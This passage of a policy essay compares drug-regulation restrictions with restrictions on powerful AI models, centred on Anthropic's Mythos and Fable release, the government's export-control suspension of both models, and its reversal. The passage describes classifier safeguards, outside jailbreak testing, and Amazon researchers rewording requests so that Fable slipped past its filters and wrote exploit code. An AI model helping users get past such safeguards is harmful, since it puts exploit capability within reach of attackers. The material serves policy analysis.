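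No rule required Anthropic to restrict Mythos's release. According to a footnote in its *System Card* (2026), the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous models. The developer Simon Willison pointed out that calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity. But in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, Willison (2026) thought the caution justified. He quoted maintainers of widely used free software, who had no stake in Anthropic's announcement and had recently begun to receive large numbers of good bug reports made with AI.

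Anthropic said it would offer such abilities to the public once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It did not say how good those safeguards had to be, so the company that would profit from the release would also decide whether they were good enough.

### Who asked for access

Federal agencies were among the first to request Mythos. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that they wanted it by mid-April, even though the Trump administration was trying to blacklist Anthropic after a dispute with the Pentagon. Foreign governments and companies also wanted it to check their own software.

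At the end of April the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. It objected over computing capacity as well as security, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

Anthropic went ahead with a larger expansion on 2 June. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. That is a good reason to help defenders quickly, but it doesn't make Mythos safer. Anthropic widened access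 at this step because defenders wanted the model and rivals were catching up, and the only protection was vetting partners.

The vetting soon caused trouble. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. If those numbers are right, nearly a third of the new partners lacked official approval. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut the company off quickly when the government asked. The firm named in news reports denied that the suspicion had any basis.

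### The release of Fable 5

Anthropic also wrote in its 2 June announcement that a public release would need "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said the safeguards were robust enough.

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for Glasswing partners on the same day, but its safeguards are different. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what Fable's users ask and what the model produces. If an exchange appears to involve hacking, most kinds of biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, a weaker model called Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

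Anthropic had evidence that this worked. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to earn rewards for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, and found none. Another outside partner sent Fable harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable complied with none of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic disclosed that result in its launch announcement and said it believed nobody can prevent such jailbreaks completely.

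None of this explains how safeguards that did not exist on 2 June were ready on 9 June. Perhaps Anthropic wrote the first statement before the last tests came in, or settled for cruder filters than it had wanted. The second explanation has some support, because the company said it had tuned the filters to catch some harmless requests so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly".

The safeguards made a release possible but don't explain why it came so quickly. Dianne Na Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, said that the company released Fable when it did because it felt more confident in its guardrails. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also filed confidential papers for a share listing just over a week earlier, and that it charged twice as much for Fable as for Opus 4.8. Anthropic had an obvious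 commercial interest in the release, but no published evidence shows that this interest overrode a safety judgment. Anthropic also kept the most dangerous abilities for vetted partners, so whether the release eroded the original restriction depends on whether the filters could keep everyone else away from those abilities.

### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a way round some of the filters. They worded their requests so that Fable identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials,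 according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The two sides describe the next day differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours asking Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified threat to national security. Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

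The letter required a government licence before Anthropic could give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because export law treats handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The letter threatened criminal penalties, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so the company shut out everyone. By contrast, TOUCH, which registers every patient who takes natalizumab, can stop one person's treatment without stopping everyone else's.

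Lutnick seems to have intended the order to take the models offline. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called him that night to say it would, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

The government never published its detailed reasons. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. Reuters saw a copy of the letter, and its report, published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), shows that Lutnick cited a general fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or similar countries might use the models, but did not set out the evidence for it.

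The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, partly because of the Korean company. Amazon's report therefore probably gave some officials an opportunity to take a step they already favoured. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic had at first dismissed the report as "not a real issue". A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, and Anthropic said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

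The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the department had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that did not treat remote use of software as an export. Fable's users reach it remotely and never receive a copy. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the case was still pending when the controls ended.

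### What people had come to depend on

Anthropic described Fable as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but that is the number who could use the model, and very few of them could have come to depend on it in three days. An early customer, the payments company Stripe, had reported that Fable did in one day a job that would have taken a team more than two months. Losing such a tool slows a company's work, but Stripe had run its business without it until that month, and Opus 4.8 was still available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies that had built Fable into their own software might suffer interruptions, and advised them to find and reroute every connection to it.

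Glasswing partners had a better claim to depend on Mythos, because some had used the preview version for more than two months. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said that many of them were using it to find flaws and test defenses. But even she described the loss mainly as an early end to a period of experimentation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Allied governments had little access to begin with. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, and the order cancelled the offer days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

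Most of the people who objected were therefore defending what they expected to gain. Patients who ask for an unapproved drug are in a similar position, except that their lives may depend on getting it.

### The open letter

The objectors organised within two days. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter on Sunday 14 June. It had more than 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and more than 50 on 15 June, according to Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026). By 16 June it had nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media counted 126 names that week, of which at least 26 belonged to current or former heads of security and 21 to chief executives.

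In their *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, Stamos and colleagues (2026) argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". They wrote that the behaviour in Amazon's report was ordinary defensive work that other models could do, including a Chinese one that anybody can download. They asked the government to lift the order. They wanted any future rules to be based on scientific tests and a democratic process, and to give companies time to fix problems.

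The signatories understood the product much better than most of laetrile's supporters understood cancer drugs. One of them, Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, had read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. But Anthropic had given her the report, and many of the other signatories build or use AI tools for a living.

Some security specialists disliked the letter. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said that the letter's statements contradicted each other, and they are in some tension. If other models can do the same work, losing these two should not hurt defenders much. The position of Joshua Saxe, who signed the letter, mostly avoids this problem. He called Mythos almost certainly the best model for finding flaws, but only an incremental advance on models already available, which would mean that the order did limited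 harm and prevented very little.

Anthropic's engineers had flown to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan.

### The new filter and its cost

Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers block more than they need to. They stop clearly dangerous requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find flaws in a program, which an attacker or a defender might make. They also block a band of probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so a trick that gets slightly past the filter should reach only that band, not the dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) places Amazon's finding in that band.

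To restore access to Fable, Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. If an attacker could keep trying, with a 1 per cent chance each time, 100 attempts would give about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The true risk is probably much lower, because Anthropic watches for repeated attempts and says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need.

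This protection also blocks harmless requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable receives a million coding requests and 100 of them come from attackers. A filter that catches 99 of those and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the rest will block about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for each attack. When Fable was launched, its filters were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would interrupt ordinary coding and debugging more often, but gave no figure. Blocked users still get an answer from Opus 4.8, though usually a weaker one.

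It is unclear whether the filter made anyone safer. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and several weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. An attacker whom the filter blocks could use one of those models instead. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its product back, but the signatories of the open letter had made the same point about other models.

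The tests don't fully resolve the government's worry, though. They show that Amazon's researchers got nothing special out of Fable, but a more determined group starting from the same gap might have. Anthropic's answer to that risk is the safety margin, but outsiders can't check how well it held because neither Amazon's report nor the agencies' test results are public.

### Whether pressure or the fix ended the suspension

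The government began to ease the ban on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable stayed banned, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. A better filter cannot explain this, because Glasswing partners use Mythos 5 with the hacking filters lifted. The government relied on knowing who the users were. Its letter listed them in an annex, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

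On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of their "diversion risks" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable was available again the next day.

For Fable, the evidence favours the technical fix. The US official who spoke to Axios said that Anthropic arrived in Washington believing it had already solved the problem, but that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged its changes inadequate. Anthropic then made more changes, which the agency heads gradually approved. The official had reason to make the process sound careful, and Anthropic reported instead that CAISI's researchers had found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may have admired the old safeguards overall and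 still wanted this gap closed, but if the old ones were that strong, the case for banning the model was weak.

The government faced pressure from the open letter, the lawsuit, and allied leaders at the G7 summit in France, who called for cooperation on safety standards. Yet the controls lasted more than two weeks after the letter. On 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials who were giving in to the industry would hardly have asked a second company to restrict its model.

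Anthropic was also under pressure, because it was preparing to sell shares while the government kept its best products off the market. One source had told Axios early on that an "attitude fix" might be enough, and Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as an uneasy truce.

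The new filter and Anthropic's promises together most likely ended the suspension, and the complaints at most made it end sooner. If the agencies did test the new safeguards and find them better, lifting the order was not erosion. If the bypass had never exposed anything dangerous, the order had little basis and the government was right to lift it regardless.

### Testing promises and verified users

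Anthropic made four commitments on 30 June:

- It would give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own staff to help them.
- It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and share the fixes for testing.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

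These steps go further than what Anthropic did before Fable, though the company had already tested Fable's safeguards with the government. A dispute still broke out three days after the release because nobody had agreed what kind of finding would justify stopping a model. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Going by Anthropic's test results, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion. Regulators might reasonably want a say in the scale, since the developers are writing it for themselves.

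Everything on the list is voluntary, and so is the testing in the president's executive order of 2 June, which asks developers to submit models 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly asked for 90 days, and Chatham House attributes the change to lobbying.

Mythos has stayed restricted. After the controls ended, Anthropic kept consulting the government about which Glasswing partners to readmit. In October it replaced invitations with an expanded Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access. Biology researchers have a similar program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same division as in June, with Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations and Fable 5.2, built on the same underlying model, for everyone else. The restricted model has become more capable, so admitting the wrong applicant could now do more damage. Mythos 5.2 scored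 76.3 per cent on one cybersecurity test, up from 61.7 for the previous version.

Anthropic has loosened one safeguard. In June it required all business customers of these models to let it store their traffic for 30 days, so that it could spot attacks spread over many requests. It admitted that the rule caused real difficulties with customers, and has since designed a system that would monitor the data on a customer's own computers. Until that system is ready, some verified security customers who were already exempt from storage may keep the exemption when they use Mythos 5.2. This is a small case of erosion by the definition used for drugs, because Anthropic offers no new safety evidence for the exemption, although its vetting of these customers limits the danger.

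## Which restrictions held, which failed, and why

The restrictions described so far lasted from a few days to several decades. The last column of the table shows where the evidence now points on balance, though much of that evidence was not available when people argued about the restriction.

| Restriction | Who held it | If nobody acted | Route of pressure | Substitute | Outcome and time | Does the evidence now support it? |
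|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sale of laetrile without approval | FDA | Shipping it stayed illegal | Courts, state legislatures | Standard treatment, for some patients | Held nationally, with a court-ordered exception for 7 to 10 years | Yes |
| Ban on saccharin | FDA | The ban would take effect | Letters to Congress | No other calorie-free sweetener | Congress blocked it within nine months | No |
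| No experimental drugs without the FDA's permission | FDA | They stayed unavailable | Courts, then legislatures | Expanded access | Congress made an exemption 11 years after the court defeat | Unsettled |
| No HIV drugs before full trials | FDA | They stayed off sale | Protests, seats on committees | AZT, for those who could take it | The FDA loosened it within six years | Mixed |
| Alosetron only through enrolled doctors | FDA and manufacturer | The rules stayed in force | Complaints about burden | Conventional treatment, which had failed | Loosened after 14 years, since ended | Mixed |
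| Checks before each natalizumab infusion | FDA and manufacturers | No infusion | Testimony to a committee | Weaker drugs | In force after 20 years | Yes |
| Blood test reports for clozapine | FDA and manufacturers | The pharmacy withheld the drug | Complaints, advocacy | None for many patients | The FDA ended it after 35 years | Mixed |
| Withdrawal of Makena | FDA | It stayed on sale | Company's hearing | None approved | Complete 49 months after the failed trial | Yes |
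| Withdrawal of Avastin for breast cancer | FDA | The use stayed approved | Hearing, over 400 submissions | Other cancer drugs | Complete 11 months after the proposal | Yes |
| Refusal to renew Translarna | European Commission | Permission would lapse | Families' appeals, re-examinations | None for most patients | Final 14 months after the committee's opinion of January 2024 | Yes |
| Promise to withdraw Relyvrio | Amylyx | It stayed on sale | Very little | Older drugs of modest benefit | The company acted within 27 days | Yes |
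| No Medicare payment for Aduhelm outside trials | Medicare | No payment | Thousands of comments | None of its kind until 2023 | Held until Biogen gave up the drug | Unsettled |
| Proof of benefit for eteplirsen | FDA's reviewers | It stayed off the market | Testimony, appeal to one official | None approved | Their superior overruled them five months after the committee's vote | Unsettled |
| Elevidys only for patients who can walk | FDA | Approval for all continued | Attacks on one official | None for most patients | Permanent four months after the proposal | Yes |
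| Sham-surgery trial before an application for AMT-130 | FDA | It stayed off the market | Petitions, senators | None that slows the disease | The FDA dropped it after five months | Unsettled |
| Removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | OpenAI | It stayed removed | Subscribers' protests | GPT-5, later GPT-5.2 | Reversed within days in 2025, in force since February 2026 | Unsettled |
| No open-ended chat for under-18s | Character.AI | Chat stayed closed | Little organised pressure | Stories and videos | In force after a year | Unsettled |
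| Mythos for vetted partners only | Anthropic | Nobody else got it | Requests from governments and companies | Weaker public models | In force, but widened after two months | Unsettled |
| Export controls on Fable and Mythos | US government | Both stayed offline | Open letter, lawsuit, talks | Opus 4.8, rival models | Lifted after 18 days | Mostly no |

Seven of these restrictions have clear evidence in their favour, and all seven held in the end, although laetrile patients had a large legal exception for years. The two with evidence mostly against them, the saccharin ban and the export controls, both failed. Campaigners against restrictions did better where the evidence was unsettled, as with eteplirsen and AMT-130. The match between evidence and outcome is only partly reassuring, because lifting a restriction can keep the evidence unsettled, as eteplirsen's long-overdue trial suggests.

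The restrictions that lasted were not always right, either. The compulsory checks on clozapine probably continued after they had stopped being useful, though nobody can say for how many years.

These cases are also famous, so they are not a random sample. They probably overstate how often restrictions come under attack, because a company that quietly accepts a refusal leaves no petitions or hearings behind. Cases where an agency stopped enforcing a rule are also easy to miss, because the agency has little reason to publicize them. Studies of many drugs at once avoid part of this problem.

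### An agency that weighs waiting against error

The best-known of these studies is the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's 2002 paper, *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval*. It treats drug review as an optimal stopping problem, in which an agency keeps learning about a drug and has to choose when to approve it. An agency that acts too early may approve a dangerous drug and damage its reputation, but patients and companies complain if it waits.

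The mathematics appears in full in a later article, Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*. Let μ be the drug's danger, meaning the rate at which it harms patients. The agency cannot see μ directly. It sees the harm that accumulates during testing, X(t) = μt + σz(t), where t is the time under review, z(t) is random noise and σ sets how large the noise is. If the variance of the agency's first guess about μ is s, its remaining uncertainty after time t is

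S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

The agency learns less from each extra month of review than from the month before. Suppose s is 4 and σ² is 12, with time in months (these numbers are invented). Uncertainty falls from 4 to 2 in the first three months, but takes another six to reach 1 and another twelve to reach 0.5.

Let A be what the agency gains politically by approving the drug, and δ the rate at which it discounts the future. If the agency knew the danger μ exactly, it would approve any drug with μ below δA. While it is still uncertain, it adds a safety margin and approves only when its estimate of μ drops to a threshold somewhat below δA. The margin shrinks as S(t) shrinks. A is larger when a disease has more patients, and when each patient has more relatives, friends and allies who will press for a drug. It is smaller when patients already have other drugs. A higher A raises the threshold,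 so approval comes sooner.

Carpenter left recalls out of the model. He assumed that an agency cannot repair its reputation by withdrawing a harmful drug, because everyone then learns that the approval was a mistake. If that is right, the FDA has less to gain from withdrawing a harmful drug promptly than patients do.

The 2002 study tested these ideas on FDA review times from 1977 to 2000. It found faster reviews for diseases with wealthier patient groups and more press coverage, according to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026). Many small groups seemed to help less, perhaps because they struggle to coordinate. Press coverage and the prominence of the disease mattered more than pressure from elected politicians.

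In Harvard Gazette's *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002), Carpenter said the FDA approved arthritis drugs faster than asthma drugs, although asthma caused more deaths and hospital admissions. He thought this was because people with arthritis tend to be older, richer and more politically active. But he also found that the agency approved drugs faster for diseases that keep people in hospital longer, which is what a sensible agency would want.

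In a companion paper, *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) studied 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, including many that the FDA never approved. An extra 289 Washington Post stories mentioning a disease (one standard deviation) were associated with approval 8.7 months sooner. That estimate comes from a smaller set of drugs, because figures on deaths and prevalence were missing for many diseases. For comparison, another of Carpenter's studies, summarised by Forrest and colleagues, found that approvals were 3.3 months faster for every 100 additional FDA staff.

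In the companion paper, a rich patient organisation was associated with faster review only for a disease's later drugs, such as the twentieth for high blood pressure, and not for the first. The model predicts the opposite, because demand should fade once patients have a treatment. Perhaps large organisations keep campaigning out of habit, or big companies aim their later drugs at diseases with strong patient groups.

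None of this proves that pressure made the FDA careless. Newspapers may write about a disease because a promising treatment is coming, and a fast review can still be thorough. Of the 15 studies that Forrest and colleagues found, ten mainly measured speed, and more than half came from two research programmes, one of them Carpenter's. But there is some evidence that hurrying does harm. A 2012 study by Carpenter and others found that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely to need serious safety warnings or to leave the market for safety reasons.

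### Testimony and money

Pressure is easier to observe at the FDA's advisory committee meetings, where members of the public can speak. Leah Rand of Harvard Medical School and her colleagues read the transcripts of meetings from 2015 to 2023 at which committees voted on new drugs or new uses for existing ones. They counted 1,481 testimonies, according to HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval*. Patients and their families gave 48 per cent of them, clinicians 21 per cent and patient advocates 10 per cent. Most speakers wanted approval. According to an interview in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025), people who took the drug in a trial and thought the side effects were not worth it seldom come.

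FDA advisory committees tend to vote for approval more often when most public speakers favour it. 3D Communications' *Do Public Hearing Participants Influence Outcomes of FDA Advisory Committee Meetings?* covers 193 meetings on new drugs and devices between 2007 and 2014. Committees voted for approval at 79 per cent of the meetings where most speakers were favourable, and at 50 per cent of those where most were not. 3D Communications is a consultancy that advises companies on these meetings, so it has an interest in showing that testimony matters.

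But a good drug produces both grateful patients and good trial results, so testimony and votes would agree even if the testimony had no influence on the committee. An analysis of 376 committee meetings, which Forrest and colleagues also review, found no link between the speakers' tone and whether the FDA later departed from its committee's advice. Speakers could still have influenced the FDA's decisions by swaying the committee, whose advice the FDA then followed. Rand's study was also not designed to settle whether speakers influence decisions.

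*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies, reports that a quarter of public speakers disclosed a financial tie to industry, such as consulting fees, research funding or shares. The odds of speaking favourably were 3.0 to 6.1 times as high for speakers with ties as for other speakers. Companies may be paying the travel of people who already like the drug, which would change who attends without changing anyone's mind.

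The true share is probably higher than a quarter. Officials must check committee members for conflicts of interest, but the FDA only recommends that public speakers disclose theirs, according to *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* in the Yale Journal on Regulation. So an official who hears 50 patients ask for a drug can't easily tell how many would have come without a company's help.

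Testimony can still be useful evidence about what patients value. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process* recounts that Ellis Unger, who opposed the approval of eteplirsen, accepted this but insisted that listening to patients "is not about basing drug approvals on anecdotal testimony". A patient can judge better than any statistician whether a year of walking is worth a risk of liver failure, but she usually can't tell whether the drug gave her that year.

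### How long failed approvals stay on sale

Every drug in the table that clearly failed its trial eventually lost its approval, but a broader count includes exceptions. Researchers identified 18 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval and then missed the main goal of a required trial. By July 2021, companies had withdrawn 11 of those uses and the FDA had revoked one, for Avastin. The other six had stayed on the label or moved to regular approval, according to the medical news site the limbic. The median time from approval to an outcome was 3.9 years, and the longest was 11.5 years.

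Neglect does not explain all six cases. Advisers had voted against withdrawal in three of them, and a drug can miss one goal in one trial and still help some patients. But cancer guidelines that doctors rely on also kept recommending several of the failed uses, much as the obstetricians' college kept supporting Makena.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* follows 46 uses approved between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 29 had regular approval, ten had been taken off the label and seven were still unresolved. Only 20 had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial, so at least nine gained regular approval without doing so.

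The same study found that the time to withdrawal had fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6. One of its researchers, in comments published by AACR, the American cancer research society, said faster withdrawal was good for patients. But some of the fall may be due to short follow-up. The study covered approvals up to 2023, so if it tracked them only briefly after that, a use approved in 2017 could not yet have taken 9.9 years to be withdrawn.

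Much of the delay comes before there are any results to dispute. Confirmatory trials have taken a median of about 3.5 years after approval to finish and have generally missed the FDA's deadline, according to HCPLive's *Follow-Up Trials for Accelerated Approval Drugs Often Miss FDA Deadline*. For four cancer uses that received early FDA approval and later lost it, the first unfavourable evidence came between 12 and 113 months after approval (Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025)). Many patients can start a drug in that time. In a study of five such uses described by RAPS, drugs that companies later withdrew accounted for 26 per cent of new treatments in the meantime.

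Doctors did respond once the trials failed. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, reports that prescribing fell quickly even though doctors could still have used the drugs, which remained available for other cancers. The same happened with Laetrile and Makena. A constituency can shrink when its members see a clear result, which is a good reason to get that result early.

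### American approvals that Europe lacks

If one regulator gives way to pressure more easily than another, we might expect it to approve drugs that the other keeps out. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals between the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) examines 814 approvals that the FDA granted between 2011 and 2023 for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases. In 271 cases, a third of the total, the European Medicines Agency had not authorised the drug for the same use by the end of 2023.

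The EMA had refused only nine of the 271 drugs, so the total doesn't show that Europe was much stricter. Companies had withdrawn applications for 11 before a decision. Another 19 had gained authorisation and then lost it or had it suspended, and 30 were authorised after 2023. The researchers concluded that companies had never submitted most of the remaining 202. Drugs from small companies, many of them American, were much less likely to reach Europe. Those companies may lack the staff for a second application, and European governments usually pay less for drugs.

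About 20 of the 610 applications that can be traced, or 3 per cent, were refused or were withdrawn before a decision. That figure may understate Europe's strictness, because a company that expects a refusal has little reason to apply. The comparison also leaves out approvals that the FDA had withdrawn. These were fewer than 2 per cent of the total, but they include the drugs for which European caution would look most justified.

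Submission timing also causes some of the gap. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays Among The FDA And Four Other Regulators* reports that companies sent 70 per cent of new drugs to the FDA first, so Americans often get a drug earlier even when every agency would approve it. Some difference in attitude probably remains. In interviews from 2012 that Forrest and colleagues summarise, regulators from both sides described the FDA as more willing to take risks and more open to patients' testimony. But the case for Europe's design has to rest on individual decisions such as those on Elevidys and Translarna, because the 814 approvals provide little evidence about it.

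### Seven explanations and their counterexamples

None of the usual explanations for why restrictions hold fits every case. The one with the best record is the presence of a second body with its own mandate. Medicare limited Aduhelm after the FDA had approved it, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban on laetrile. But a second body can also weaken a restriction, as Judge Bohanon's court did when it created the exception for laetrile.

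A body that only advises gives much weaker protection, since the agency can overrule it or choose not to consult it. The share of newly approved drugs reviewed by an FDA advisory committee fell from 59 per cent in 2011 to 6 per cent in 2021. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval and colleagues, 2023) found that when the FDA disagreed with its advisers between 2010 and 2021, it was usually more willing to approve than they were. Two earlier studies, covering years up to 2015, had found the FDA more cautious than its advisers when they disagreed. The agency may have become more lenient, or the studies may have counted different kinds of vote.

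*Rules written in statute* helped against laetrile, because the Supreme Court could point to a text with no exception for the dying. They failed with saccharin, where Congress suspended the effect of the Delaney clause, which left no room for judgment. A rule that rigid will sooner or later produce a result that almost nobody can defend, and its opponents then need to win only one vote in Congress to suspend it.

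The powers that Congress gave the FDA in 2022 have met little resistance so far. The agency used its faster withdrawal procedure in February 2024 on melphalan flufenamide, but nobody fought the decision because the blood cancer drug had been off the US market for some time, according to MDedge. The power to require that a confirmatory trial start before approval looks more useful. In March 2024 Regeneron announced that approval of its lymphoma drug odronextamab would have to wait until such a trial had enrolled patients.

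*One official's discretion* can keep a restriction in place when a legislature would abandon it, but the result depends on who has the job. Margaret Hamburg ordered the end of Avastin's breast cancer use against intense opposition, and Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market. Judged only by what happened with eteplirsen and AMT-130, this would look like the weakest arrangement.

*Limits set before users exist* should meet less resistance, since nobody yet relies on the product. Medicare's rule on Aduhelm fits this explanation, as does the contrast with Makena, which doctors had prescribed for years. Eteplirsen doesn't fit, because families across the country had already organised around what they hoped it would do, though only a few boys had taken it. Mythos doesn't fit either, since Anthropic widened access within two months. Elevidys is a counterexample in the other direction,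 because the FDA narrowed its use after hundreds of boys had received it, and the limit has held.

*Expiry by default* forced Translarna's maker to keep asking for permission. It did much less to restrict saccharin, because Congress kept extending a temporary exemption. Expiry seems to work better on one person's access than on a whole product, because people don't write to Congress when one natalizumab patient's authorisation lapses.

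*An available substitute* should weaken a campaign, as Carpenter's model predicts, and adjustable newer models may have made GPT-4o easier to retire in February 2026. But OpenAI also offered a substitute in August 2025 and still backed down within days. A substitute helps only if users agree that it does the same job, and many GPT-4o users plainly didn't. A restriction can also hold without a substitute, since Makena left the market with no approved alternative.

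Visible victims led to stronger drug laws after thalidomide and made it easier to restrict Elevidys after the liver deaths. They were not enough to keep alosetron off the market, because the patients it had helped were also visible and outnumbered those it had harmed.

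## How dependence on AI differs from dependence on a drug

Patients who wanted laetrile could argue that they were risking only their own lives, but people who want a powerful AI model can rarely argue this. A company asking for a model that is good at breaking into software can accept the risk to its own computers, but it can't consent for a hospital that somebody else attacks with that model. The argument from personal choice is therefore much weaker for AI, which makes a restriction easier to justify.

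Drug regulators already treat harm to other people differently than harm to the patient. For example, the FDA still requires pregnancy tests for patients on thalidomide because the tests protect a fetus. Companion chatbots are closer to ordinary drugs, since GPT-4o mostly endangered its users.

AI can also harm many people at once. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that when essential institutions share models, their failures may be correlated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 banks has a 1 per cent chance a year of a serious AI failure. If the banks use separate systems that fail independently, an average of one bank a year has such a failure, and regulators soon learn how big the risk is. If all 100 use one model with one flaw, the average is the same, but the failures hit every bank together, about once a century. Regulators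 would then have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failure in the first 30 years.

A restriction on AI can be hard to keep even when it is easy to justify, because the people an AI failure would harm are unlikely to organise. Like the future victims of a poorly tested drug, they are scattered and do not know who they are.

### When the customer is an army

Patients and drug companies led most of the campaigns against the FDA. Businesses, armies and governments also depend on AI, and a government that uses a model has its own reasons to want fewer limits on it. In a 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the US Defense Department wanted fewer limits on the company's models.

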